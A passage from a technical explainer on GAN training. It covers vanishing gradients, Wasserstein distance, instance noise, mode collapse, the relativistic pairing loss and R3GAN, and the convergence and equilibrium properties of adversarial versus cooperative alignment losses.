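That number has an explanation. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that against an optimal discriminator, a step on this loss follows the gradient of

KL(generated, real) − 2 JSD.

In the shift example, the KL divergence is θ²/2. Its slope at θ = 10 is 10, and the JSD term adds almost nothing to that. The JSD term has a minus sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. At θ = 1 it cancels about 40% of the KL term's slope.

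The formula applies only if both distributions have densities. If they lie on thin sets, the KL divergence is infinite. The gradient of −log D is, up to sign, the slope of D divided by D, and a nearly perfect discriminator makes both close to zero at generated samples, so the generator learns from the ratio of two small errors. Arjovsky and Bottou model these errors as independent Gaussian noise and prove that the gradient then has infinite variance. Their model overstates the problem because it allows D to be zero or negative, which a sigmoid output never is. They also concede that the independence assumption is too strong.

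Their measurements are better evidence. In the same experiment with frozen DCGANs, the gradient of the non-saturating loss grew and became noisier as the discriminator trained, except when the DCGAN had already converged. In every case, updates with these gradients clearly lowered image quality. So the non-saturating loss replaces a gradient that is too small with one that is often large and unreliable, and practitioners still have to avoid training the discriminator too far.

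### The Wasserstein distance

Another option is to replace the JSD with a measure that depends on how far apart the distributions are. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It equals |θ| for both the two line segments and the shift example, so its slope at θ = 10 is 1.

This definition requires searching over all ways of moving the probability, which is intractable for images. By a standard duality result, the Wasserstein distance is also the largest possible difference between a critic's average score on real data and its average score on generated data, provided that the critic's slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. In the shift example, a linear critic ψx with ψ between −1 and 1 is enough, and the best choice of ψ gives a distance of |θ|.

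Without the limit on its slope, the critic could make this difference arbitrarily large. With the limit, the gradient improves as the critic is trained further. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a discriminator and a critic to optimality on two Gaussians. The discriminator became flat around the generated data, while the critic became nearly a straight line. Their critic's loss also fell as images improved. In ordinary GAN training, the discriminator's estimate of the JSD often stayed near 0.69 whether the images were good or had collapsed to one meaningless picture.

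The method has several drawbacks. Training is still a game, so the circling remains. The slope is 1 at both θ = 0.01 and θ = 10, so gradient descent against an optimal critic keeps stepping over the solution unless the steps shrink. Arjovsky and colleagues took five critic steps per generator step, and training sometimes became unstable when the critic used an optimiser with momentum.

The weakest part of *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) was how it limited the critic's slope. It clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, a method the paper itself calls "clearly terrible". If the clipping range is wide, the critic takes a long time to train, and if it is narrow, gradients vanish inside a deep critic. Clipping also caps the slope at some unknown number instead of 1, so the losses of models with different critics can't be compared. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping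 with the WGAN-GP gradient penalty. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) describes this as a significant improvement, though training with this penalty failed to converge on the Dirac-GAN.

### Adding noise

Another option is to keep the JSD and add instance noise to the data, which also damps the circling. The noise gives both distributions a smooth, positive density everywhere, so no discriminator can separate them perfectly. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026) notes that the noisy distributions have such a density even when the clean data have none.

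The two line segments show how much noise is needed. With noise of standard deviation σ, their JSD equals that of two Gaussians θ/σ standard deviations apart. If the segments are one unit apart, σ = 0.5 gives a JSD of 0.34 and a useful slope. With σ = 0.1, the segments are ten standard deviations apart, as in the shift example at θ = 10, and the JSD is flat again.

Adding more noise helps when the two sets are far apart but hurts when they are close. In the shift example, noise with σ = 10 raises the slope at θ = 10 from 0.000002 to 0.02. But at θ = 0.1 it makes the JSD about 100 times smaller, so the remaining error is much harder to detect. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) also reports that a larger σ gives better gradients but makes the model learn a noisy distribution, and that the best σ depends on the distance between the two sets and the discriminator's capacity. Because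 of this trade-off, Arjovsky and Bottou suggest reducing the noise during training.

They also warn against training the discriminator on noisy samples while the generator trains on clean ones. The generator's clean images lie on a thin set that the discriminator's noisy training data almost never hit, so the discriminator can make errors there without increasing its loss, and the generator will exploit them.

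Gradient penalties can give some of the effect of added noise without blurring anything. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* reports a 2017 result by Roth and colleagues that a gradient penalty on the original GAN loss approximates this effect.

### Cooperative losses can go flat too

A density model Q gives an upper bound on the JSD, and the bound is tight when Q fits the mixture of the mapped domains. But the JSD is flat when the domains are far apart, so a tight bound is flat there too. The table shows the results for three choices of Q in the shift example at θ = 10, each fitted as well as its form allows.

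| Density model Q at θ = 10 | Bound (nats) | Slope for the map |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian with variance 1, N(5, 1) | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| One Gaussian with adjustable variance, N(5, 26) | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| Equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(10, 1) | 0.693 | 0.000002 |

The worst-fitting Q gives the map the most useful gradient. Its only peak is at 5, halfway between the clusters, so moving the mapped samples towards the real data raises their density under Q. The two-component Q has a peak at 10, where the mapped samples already are. Moving them in either direction lowers their average density, so they stay there and the loss does not change.

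Usman, Sud and colleagues recognised this problem in LRMF, their single-map method. They analysed a case where each dataset has two clusters and Q is a mixture of two Gaussians. When the datasets are far apart, the best Q places one wide Gaussian over each dataset. In their simulation, with 100,000 samples, the gradient shrank roughly like exp(−μ²), where μ is the distance between the datasets. LRMF's failure to align raw USPS and MNIST images looks like the same problem, since the shared model settled into a separate bump over each dataset.

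The score-based method SAUB has no obvious protection against vanishing gradients either. Gong, Lim and Inouye train the encoder with the score at the smallest noise level, to approximate the score of the clean codes. If two domains' codes form separate clusters, an accurate score points each code back to the centre of its own cluster.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient of their loss can vanish when the domains are disjoint and Q fits very well. They say this did not happen in their experiments because alternating training never fits Q completely, and they conjecture that a partly fitted Q gives a smoother bound than the JSD. They did not test this explanation and call for more analysis. The first two rows of the table are consistent with the conjecture, but those results depend on Q being unable to form two peaks. With a more flexible Q, the gradient vanishes if Q fits the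 domains separately before the maps bring them together.

### The plateau experiment and the noisy bound

Gong, Usman and colleagues show that Q can fit the domains' separate codes before the encoder aligns them. They drew 500 samples from each of two Gaussians, with means of −20 and 20 and variance 1, and trained VAUB, the encoder-decoder version of the upper bound, to align them. Q, a mixture of two Gaussians, soon fitted the two separate clusters of codes, and the loss went flat although the domains were still apart. VAUB eventually escaped this plateau, but only after a long time.

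Their remedy is to add noise to the code just before evaluating Q, replacing −log Q(z) with −log Q(z + ε) and leaving the rest of the loss unchanged. The resulting loss, NVAUB, is an upper bound on the noisy JSD, which is the JSD between the domains' codes after adding Gaussian noise to both. They prove that the noisy JSD is zero only when the clean distributions match, so in principle the noise does not change the solution. With a noise level of 10, training no longer got stuck on the plateau.

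The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but they designed it to do so, with a Q that has one component per domain and a single noise level. They also tested the noise on real images by adapting a classifier from MNIST to MNIST-M, a version with photographic backgrounds. The noise raised average accuracy over five runs from 75.53% to 76.47%. They do not report the spread between runs, so the real gain may be small or zero.

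Noise can also remove false minima. Suppose the fixed data have clusters at 0 and 10, and the mapped data have clusters at θ and θ + 10. At θ = 10, one mapped cluster covers the fixed cluster at 10, but the other is at 20, where there are no fixed data. The JSD is about 0.35 there and rises if θ moves in either direction, so gradient descent stops with half the data aligned. Gong, Usman and colleagues plot a case of this kind. Enough noise merges the clusters and removes the false minimum.

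The noisy bound is never tight at a fixed noise level, because it uses the entropies of the clean codes instead of those of the noisy codes, which are higher. In the shift example with σ = 10, the gap is 2.31 nats even at perfect alignment. A constant gap would not matter, but this one shrinks as the codes spread out. For Gaussian codes with standard deviation a, it is ½ log(1 + σ²/a²), which at σ = 10 falls to 0.35 nats when a = 10. The maps can therefore lower the loss by stretching the codes until the noise is too small to help.

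An upper bound does have one advantage here. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, for noise that stays within a bounded region, the Wasserstein distance between the clean distributions is at most

2√V + 2C √(noisy JSD),

where V is the total variance of the noise and C is the diameter of the region that contains the noisy data. Gong, Usman and colleagues point out that a discriminator cannot make use of this result, because it only gives a lower bound on the noisy JSD. A density model gives an upper bound, which one can put into the formula. The guarantee is loose for images, though. With noise of 0.1 per pixel on a 64 × 64 colour image, the first term alone is about 22, and two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most 111 apart.

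The flat slope thus comes from the JSD rather than the min-max game. At θ = 10, a Wasserstein critic gives the map a slope of 1 even though the two play a min-max game, while a perfectly fitted density model Q that shares the map's loss gives it a slope of 0.000002. Sharing a loss removes the circling, but at this distance it provides a useful slope only if Q fits badly or noise is added.

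## Why do GANs lose part of the data?

A generator can get useful gradients throughout training and still produce only part of the data. This failure is called mode collapse, after the modes, or peaks, of a distribution. In a collection of handwritten digits, each digit forms at least one mode, so a generator that draws only perfect 1s has dropped the other nine digits. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes complete collapse, where every input gives the same output, as rare and partial collapse as common. A partly collapsed generator might repeat the same colours and textures, or show one dog from many angles.

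The problem is hard to see in individual images. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that losing modes generally makes samples look better, since the generator can use its capacity for the most typical images.

The JSD penalises a generator for missing modes. If the data form two equally common clusters and the generator covers only one, the JSD is 0.216 nats, and matching both would bring it to zero. The penalty is small for rare data, at 0.036 nats for missing a tenth of the data and 0.0035 for missing a hundredth. But according to the tutorial, GANs also collapse when they approximate KL(real, generated), which is infinite if a cluster is missing, and generators often cover even fewer modes than minimising the JSD would give. The main causes therefore seem to lie in the adversarial game and the discriminator, and several of them can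 act in the same run.

### Replying to a fixed discriminator

Each generator step treats the current discriminator D as fixed. Metz and colleagues observe that the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to put every sample at the single point where D is highest. Suppose the real clusters are at 0 and 4, and D outputs 0.6 at 0 and 0.5 at 4. The generator's loss, the average of log(1 − D), is −0.80 if it splits its samples evenly between the clusters and −0.92 if it puts them all at 0, so it lowers its loss by dropping the cluster at 4. The next discriminator updates lower D at 0, and the generator's best response is then to move all its samples to 4.

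The tutorial describes this as a change in the order of optimisation. In GAN theory, D is first maximised for each generator, and the generator then minimises the result. If D must instead be fixed before the generator is chosen, its best output is ½ everywhere, and every generator then gets the same loss, whether or not it has collapsed. Gradient descent-ascent does not clearly favour either order.

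Metz and colleagues trained a small GAN on eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. The generator covered one cluster at a time and moved from one to the next without settling. Their unrolled GAN simulates K further discriminator updates before each generator step and passes the generator's gradient back through them. The gradient then accounts for how the discriminator's output would fall wherever generated samples concentrate. With K = 10, the generator soon covered all eight clusters.

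They also built a harder test, now known as StackedMNIST. Each image stacks three random MNIST digits as its red, green and blue channels, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. A pretrained digit classifier can then count how many combinations a generator produces. These are the average counts for two sizes of discriminator:

| Discriminator size | K = 0 (ordinary GAN) | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
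|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the generator's | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| Half of the generator's | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Looking ahead by five or ten steps helped in both cases. But doubling the size of the discriminator, without looking ahead, raised the count from 31 to 628. That is more than the smaller discriminator reached with ten steps of looking ahead, so the order of play can't be the whole explanation.

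### Discriminators too small to detect the loss

A discriminator of limited size can make only a limited number of comparisons. Suppose the real data follow N(0, 1) and the critic is linear, ψx, so it compares only the means. A generator that always outputs 0 has the right mean, so this critic gives its output the same average score as the real data. If the critic also has a term in x², the generator must match the variance too, which it can do by outputting −1 and +1 equally often. Against a critic with five parameters, one for each power of x up to x⁵, the generator needs only three values, with 0 output two thirds of the time and √3 and −√3 a sixth of the time each. In general, n values with suitable probabilities can match the average of every power up to 2n − 1, so the variety that the critic can enforce grows in proportion to its number of parameters.

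Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks. If the discriminator has p parameters, a large enough random sample of real images gives nearly the same value of the training objective as the full distribution, whatever the discriminator's weights. It is enough for the sample size to grow slightly faster than p and in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the difference in the objective that one is willing to ignore. A generator that reproduces only those images therefore does almost as well as a perfect one.

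This shows that a collapsed generator can win, but not that training produces one. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) tested whether it does by training DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes and estimating how many distinct images each generator could produce. The estimate uses the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, so the number of days in a year can be estimated from how many people it takes to find a match. For the two smallest discriminators, a batch of 400 images contained near-duplicates at least half the time. If all the images were equally likely, that would mean at most about 115,000 distinct ones. Variety grew almost in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off.

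The theorem also does not rule out better discriminators. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that designing a discriminator to be good at distinguishing the outputs of a particular family of generators can, in principle, reduce mode collapse.

However, a large discriminator can become so steep between the training samples that a single generated sample dominates the gradient of its batch. Thanh-Tung and colleagues point out that this can itself cause collapse. If the dominant sample is very close to a real image, the next update moves many other generated samples towards that image.

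### Discriminators that forget

The discriminator trains on the generator's current output and never sees earlier output again. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, studied how this affects its scores, using the same arrangement of eight clusters in a circle. The discriminator at step 3,500 classified the generated samples from step 3,000 as real. A generator can therefore return to a place that the discriminator had learned to reject, and in their experiment the samples went round the circle indefinitely.

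Forgetting and collapse make each other worse. When the generated samples sit in one small region, the discriminator can separate them from the real data with a crude rule that gives points higher scores the further they are from that region. This rule gives all the generated samples gradients in nearly the same direction, so they move as a group instead of spreading out.

Thanh-Tung and Tran also looked for forgetting on MNIST by plotting the discriminator's output along a random straight line through each real image. A good discriminator's output should peak at the real image, since moving away in either direction only adds noise. At step 100,000 the output fell steadily along the line for every image they plotted, and at step 200,000 it rose steadily. The pattern appeared in all ten runs. A convolutional GAN trained on faces did much better, but one trained on CIFAR-10 had the same problem.

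With gradient penalties such as R1, the discriminator's output on MNIST peaked at the real images throughout training, and the samples were better and more varied. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) gives the same diagnosis and reports that adapting training to prevent forgetting improved results with little extra computation.

The circling on the eight clusters is consistent with both forgetting and the order of play, and the two explanations can both be true. The generator's best reply to a fixed discriminator explains why samples bunch together, and forgetting explains why the bunch can return to a cluster it has left.

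### One decision boundary for every sample

*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) identifies the loss itself as another cause. The ordinary GAN loss rewards a generated sample for being on the real side of the discriminator's decision boundary, wherever it lands on that side. Suppose the real data are at 0 and 4 and all the generated samples start at −3. The discriminator puts a boundary between −3 and 0, and the generated samples move just past it. The boundary then shifts to separate them from the real data again. The samples and the boundary can keep moving around 0 in this way, with nothing to move any sample to 4.

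Sun and colleagues analysed this with two real points, two generated points and a perfect discriminator. The loss then depends only on which real points the generated points land on. If both land on the same real point, the JSD is 0.216. To fix this, one of them has to move to the other real point, and the JSD is 0.347 while it is on the way. Any move out of the collapsed state therefore raises the loss, so the collapsed state is a local minimum.

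With n real and n generated points, an arrangement is a local minimum if every generated point is on a real point but at least one real point is uncovered. There are nⁿ − n! such arrangements. For ten points, that is about ten billion, compared with 3.6 million arrangements that cover all ten real points.

### Judging each fake against a real sample

The remedy that Sun and colleagues analyse is the relativistic pairing loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed earlier. It pairs each generated sample with a real one and looks only at the difference between their scores. For a pair, the discriminator tries to lower

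log(1 + exp(score of the generated sample − score of the real sample)).

The generator tries to raise it or, in the non-saturating version, to lower the same expression with the two scores swapped.

Suppose again that the real data are at 0 and 4 and all the generated samples are at 0. In half the pairs, the real sample is also at 0, so the two scores are equal and the discriminator's loss is log 2, whatever its weights. In the other half, the real sample is at 4, and the discriminator can push the loss towards zero by scoring 4 far above 0. The average loss is ½ log 2, or 0.347. If one generated sample moves away from 0, the average loss doesn't change until that sample reaches 4.

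The table gives both losses for the two-point problem, on a scale where a perfect match is 0. On this scale, the ordinary loss equals the JSD.

| Position of the two generated points | Ordinary loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Both on the same real point | 0.216 | 0.347 |
| One on a real point, one elsewhere | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| One on each real point | 0 | 0 |

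Sun and colleagues prove that, under the paired loss, any arrangement of any number of points has a path to a perfect match along which the loss never rises. They add that a training algorithm may not find this path. The table shows that the loss can stay constant along most of the path, so the result rules out traps but does not guarantee a gradient for training to follow.

They then trained small networks on two clusters, at 0 and 4. With the ordinary loss, the discriminator's loss fell to about 0.48, the value for a collapsed generator (log 2 − 0.216). Its outputs were then close to ⅓ at 0 and 1 at 4, as the theory predicts for a generator stuck at 0. With the paired loss, the generator also collapsed but escaped in about 800 steps, roughly three times as fast as with the ordinary loss.

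The paired loss's gains on real images depended on the dataset, the normalisation and the width of the networks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered FID from 49.1 to 33.8 with a plain convolutional network. With spectral normalisation, a standard way of limiting how steep the discriminator can be, it lowered FID only from 28.1 to 27.2. On STL-10, another collection of small photographs, the paired loss without spectral normalisation did slightly worse than the ordinary loss, with an FID of 52.5 against 50.4. Its advantage was often larger when the networks were narrow. In a residual network with a quarter of the usual channels, FID on CIFAR-10 was 31.3 with the paired loss and 45.2 with the ordinary one.

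### R3GAN

The paired loss does not stop the circling. In the Dirac-GAN, the difference in scores is ψθ, so the game is the same as before. Huang and colleagues prove that training on the paired loss alone does not always converge, but that it does converge when it starts close to equilibrium and includes either R1, a gradient penalty on real samples, or R2, a gradient penalty on generated samples. Their model, R3GAN, uses the paired loss with both penalties.

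They tested the combination on StackedMNIST, using small networks and four versions of the loss:

| Loss | Combinations covered (of 1,000) | KL(generated, real) |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, R1 only | training diverged | – |

Training was stable only with both penalties, while coverage of the data depended on the paired loss. Without R2, training with the paired loss stayed unstable even when the weight of R1 was varied from 0.1 to 100. Huang and colleagues explain that generated samples are far from the real ones early in training, so R1, which penalises the discriminator at real samples, hardly affects it where the generator needs it.

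The last column compares how often each combination appears. A generator that produced 693 combinations equally often would have a KL of 0.367, so the ordinary loss also gave very uneven frequencies.

The figure of 693 comes from one small architecture, though, and unpaired losses can cover more combinations. Huang and colleagues list 940 for StyleGAN2 and 959 for WGAN-GP, neither of which uses pairing. With its full architecture, R3GAN again covered all 1,000, and its KL fell to 0.029.

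A perfect count does not show that the images within each combination vary, since a generator with one fixed picture for each combination would also score 1,000. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) treats this loss of variety within modes as a separate failure with different remedies. Huang and colleagues therefore also report recall, which estimates how much of the real data the generated images cover. On FFHQ at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN's recall was 0.49 and StyleGAN2's was 0.43. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps.

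R3GAN also improved FID on FFHQ, from StyleGAN2's 3.78 to 2.75. Most of that gain probably comes from the architecture. In a series of shorter runs, Huang and colleagues started with StyleGAN2, which had an FID of 7.52. Removing its special features raised the FID to 12.46, switching to the new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and modernising the networks then lowered it to 7.05. They argue that the stable loss made the simpler, more modern networks trainable. That may be true, but no step in the series tests it by combining the modern networks with the old loss.

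Other groups have since adopted the combination. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) uses the paired loss with approximate versions of both penalties, and *AgentGarten* (2026) uses it with the exact penalties to train a video model. However, *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) generally found relativistic GANs less stable than Wasserstein GANs. Without extra regularisation, the relativistic GANs' FID on MNIST averaged 102 with a standard deviation of 184, so some runs must have failed badly.

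### Why an invertible map does not shrink to a point

Cooperative training with invertible maps does not have this incentive to bunch samples together. Let the data follow N(0, 1), let the map multiply every point by s, and let the density model Q be fixed at N(0, 1). In the alignment upper bound loss, the average of −log Q(sx) is s²/2 plus a constant, and the Jacobian term is −log s. Leaving out the constant, the loss is

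−log s + s²/2.

The loss s²/2 − ln s, where s is the spread of the samples, is lowest at s = 1, where it equals 0.5. It is 2.31 at s = 0.1 and 4.61 at s = 0.01, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. Its slope is s − 1/s, so below s = 1 the loss rises more steeply as s shrinks. A GAN generator's loss has no term for how spread out its samples are, so only the discriminator can penalise bunching.

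If Q is instead learnable and refits to N(0, s²) after every change in s, the first term gains log s, which cancels the Jacobian term, so the loss is the same for every s. Shrinking does no harm if all the domains shrink together, since the JSD between them stays the same.

If one domain stays fixed at N(0, 1) and only the other shrinks, the penalty returns. With Q refitted to the pooled data, the bound on the JSD is

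½ log((1 + s²)/2) − ½ log s,

which is 0 at s = 1, 0.81 at s = 0.1 and 1.96 at s = 0.01. The JSD itself can never exceed 0.693, so the upper bound punishes collapse more severely than the quantity it bounds.

This protects against shrinking to a point but not against missing a cluster. In the earlier example with two fixed clusters and two mapped clusters, the JSD had a false minimum where only one pair overlapped, and the loss has the same false minimum when Q is well fitted.

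Invertible maps can also drop clusters if they train on a different loss. In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) trained linear flows to minimise KL(generated, target), a common choice when the target's density is known but samples from it are not available. This loss averages over generated samples only, so missing one of two equal clusters raises it by only log 2. In their test a perfect solution existed, but runs from different random starting weights ended with different numbers of clusters. They prove that some collapsed solutions are stable, so gradient descent does not leave them.

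The same study also covered flow matching, which trains a flow to follow known paths from noise to data. Flow matching had no stable collapsed solutions, but it learned clusters one after another, and the smaller ones took longer. If training stops too early, the model still misses the rare data.

### How cooperative methods lose information

Encoder-decoder methods such as VAUB can fail in a different way, called posterior collapse, where the encoder matches the domains by ignoring its input and outputting pure noise.

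The unweighted VAUB loss does not prevent the encoder from discarding information about the input. With an ideal decoder and an ideal Q, the loss equals the entropy of the original data within each domain plus the JSD between the domains' codes. Neither quantity depends on how much the codes reveal about the input. For data from N(0, 1), an encoder that keeps almost everything and one that outputs pure noise both have a loss of 1.419 nats, provided that their codes match across domains. The informative encoder has a lower loss only with the β weight that Gong and colleagues add.

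Posterior collapse is in some ways the opposite of mode collapse. A GAN generator with mode collapse produces too little variety. An encoder with posterior collapse can produce codes that have exactly the right distribution but no connection to the data, so comparing distributions alone cannot detect the problem.

### Clusters that an invertible map cannot join or split

Flows keep all the information, but they cannot change the number of separate clusters. A flow and its inverse are both continuous, so a flow can stretch or bend a cluster but cannot split it or merge it with another. In one dimension, such a map must always rise or always fall, so it keeps neighbouring points next to each other. If it sends one half of a bell curve to a cluster on the left and the other half to a cluster on the right, the points in the middle must land in between.

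When the gap between the clusters has a little density, an exact map exists but is extremely steep. To turn N(0, 1) into an equal mixture of N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1), the map needs a slope of about 268,000 at the midpoint. A network can only approximate such a steep map, so some samples land in the gap. If the gap is completely empty, no flow can produce the target distribution exactly. A linear flow also cannot split one cluster into several, so Brandon and colleagues gave their starting and target distributions the same number of clusters.

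The limit remains even when each domain has its own flow, as in Cho and colleagues' method. If the flows for domains A and B matched perfectly in the shared space, applying A's flow and then the inverse of B's would give an invertible map from A to B. No such map exists when A has two separate clusters and B has one. A non-invertible encoder can merge A's clusters, but it loses the difference between them.

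GAN generators can collapse because they can map different regions of noise to the same image. They are also continuous, so a generator whose noise comes from a single Gaussian cannot split that noise cleanly into separate clusters, and even one that covers every mode will produce a few images that fall between modes.

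## What can each family guarantee?

Both families provably match the distributions if the networks have unlimited capacity and training finds the best possible solution. Much less can be proved about the networks people actually train, and what can be proved differs between the two families.

### At the ideal optimum

For a GAN, the proof follows from the link between V and the JSD. A generator that can produce any distribution does best against the optimal discriminator by reproducing the data distribution. According to Mescheder and colleagues, the game's unique Nash equilibrium is a perfect generator paired with a discriminator that gives the data a score of zero.

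Cho and colleagues prove a counterpart for the alignment upper bound (AUB). If the maps can be any invertible functions, the mapped distributions match at every global minimum of the loss, whatever density models Q may choose from. This is surprising, because a weak Q gives a loose bound. The reason is clear once the loss is in a different form:

L = Σ wⱼ KL(Tⱼ(Xⱼ), Q) + Σ wⱼ H(Xⱼ).

The entropies of the original data do not depend on the maps or on Q. Each KL term is zero if that domain's mapped data follow Q exactly, and for continuous distributions some invertible map always achieves this. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same for every Q, even a weak one, and reaching it requires all the mapped domains to match Q and therefore each other.

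Even an unlimited generator can learn the wrong distribution if the discriminator is weak. For example, the linear critic could not distinguish a constant output from N(0, 1).

The minimum in the AUB theorem is taken over all invertible functions, including discontinuous ones, but flows are continuous. Real flows may therefore not reach that minimum, in which case the choice of Q matters again.

The theorem also assumes that every domain has a density, which the distribution of photographs probably lacks. Suppose the second number in every record is 0. A flow can stretch that coordinate by a factor of 1,000 without moving any data point, and the Jacobian term then lowers the loss by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Stretching further lowers the loss without limit, so it has no minimum.

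### What a shared loss guarantees during training

If the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance moved, a gradient descent step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least (slope)²/(2L). For example, if L = 1 and the loss starts 1 nat above its minimum, at most 20,000 steps can begin at a point where the slope is 0.01 or more, regardless of the number of parameters. This guarantees that gradient descent reaches a nearly flat point, but not that it reaches a global minimum.

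So the slope must approach zero, and training approaches a stationary point. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) summarises known results showing that, with noisy batches, stochastic gradient descent on a single loss converges to stationary points and avoids saddle points.

A stationary point may align the distributions poorly. The false minimum where only one of two clusters overlaps is stationary, and the plateau in the shift example at θ = 10 with a well-fitted Q is effectively stationary. The AUB theorem covers global minima and the descent argument covers stationary points, so together they do not show that training aligns the distributions. SAUB does not have the descent guarantee because its encoder and score network train on different losses.

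### Convergence close to an equilibrium

Adversarial training is a game, so no single quantity has to fall, and most convergence proofs apply only near an equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues discuss two from 2017. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that ordinary GAN training converges from a nearby start, with small enough steps, if the real and generated samples occupy the same region near the equilibrium. Heusel and colleagues proved convergence when the generator and discriminator have separate learning rates, assuming that the best discriminator's parameters change continuously as the generator changes.

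The Dirac-GAN, with one real point and one generated point, meets neither condition. The two points coincide only when θ = 0, and when they differ there is no best discriminator, since a steeper slope always separates them better. Its endless circling during training therefore contradicts neither proof.

Mescheder and colleagues also sort training methods by whether they converge from a nearby start:

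| Method | Real and generated data both have densities | Either may lie on a thin set |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN loss, no penalty | converges | may not |
| Wasserstein GAN, with clipping or WGAN-GP | may not | may not |
| Instance noise, R1 or R2 | converges | converges |

These results assume that an equilibrium exists and that training starts near it. For a GAN, the first assumption usually means that the generator can reproduce the data exactly.

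### Games with no equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, prove that without such a generator the game may have no equilibrium. In a one-dimensional version of one of their cases, the data follow N(0, 4). The generator multiplies noise from N(0, 1) by w and adds u, with w limited to between −1 and 1, so its samples are always less spread out than the data. Spectral normalisation imposes a similar limit on real networks.

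The closest the generator can get is N(0, 1). The best discriminator against it is

D*(x) = 1 / (1 + 2 exp(−3x²/8)),

which is ⅓ at x = 0 and rises towards 1 on both sides, because extreme values are more likely to be real. If the discriminator now stays fixed, the generator can lower its loss by moving its samples in either direction. Shifting them by 2 lowers the average of log(1 − D) from −0.58 to −1.62, and larger shifts lower it without limit. The same happens for any other u and w, since the data are always wider than the samples. No pair of networks exists in which neither can improve alone.

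The Wasserstein GAN in the same set-up does have an equilibrium if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, so a mismatch does not always rule one out.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard versions of GANs on MNIST and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more steps. In all six runs the generator's loss fell quickly, which could not have happened at a Nash equilibrium, and the images lost all their quality.

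Cooperative training doesn't have this problem. Once the shared loss reaches a minimum, neither model can lower it alone, so the maps would stay where they are if their training continued with Q frozen.

As an alternative, Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may respond to each change in the generator but is penalised for moving far. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that an infinite penalty weight keeps the discriminator fixed and gives the Nash equilibrium. A weight of zero gives the Stackelberg equilibrium, where the generator moves first and the discriminator then responds without penalty. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the solution GAN theory describes. It exists under mild conditions and is N(0, 1) in the example above.

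### Stable points that are not equilibria

GAN training can settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and with WGAN-GP on a mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then computed the largest eigenvalues of the game's matrix of derivatives at the best-performing parameters from each run. In most cases, these indicated a stable point with strong rotation around it, so the circling seen in two-parameter games also occurs in real networks.

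With the discriminator held fixed, the generator's loss was always at a saddle point, meaning that the generator could lower its loss by moving in some direction. The generated images still scored well.

A small game shows how such a point can be stable. The generator has parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the discriminator has φ, and the point in question is θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 with φ = 0. With φ frozen, the generator's loss is

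(θ₂ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ − 1)²,

so gradient descent pushes θ₁ away from 1. But near this point, θ₁ moves at the rate (θ₁ − 1) + φ, while φ moves at the rate −5(θ₁ − 1) − 4(θ₂ − 1). If θ₁ rises above 1, φ soon turns negative and pulls it back. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is still but stays in place if the saddle spins fast enough.

This would explain why the images deteriorated when Farnia and Ozdaglar froze their discriminators. Berard and colleagues conclude that a good generator may not need a Nash equilibrium, so proofs of convergence to one may concern the wrong goal.

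### Cycles that attract

Training can also settle into a cycle that contains no stationary point. Hsieh and colleagues start from the game xy, which is the shift game with different letters, and add a small term:

xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴), with ε = 0.01.

One player lowers this by changing x and the other raises it by changing y. Without the extra term, extragradient spirals in to (0, 0). The extra term pushes (x, y) outwards when it is near (0, 0) and inwards when it is far away, and these effects balance at a distance of about √(4/3), or 1.15. Hsieh and colleagues prove that plain descent-ascent, extragradient, optimistic steps and alternating updates all end up circling at about that distance.

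The proof assumes step sizes that shrink towards zero. With a constant step of 0.1, extragradient's damping is about ten times stronger than the extra term, and the pair goes to (0, 0). This point is not an equilibrium either, because the maximising player gains by moving y up or down.

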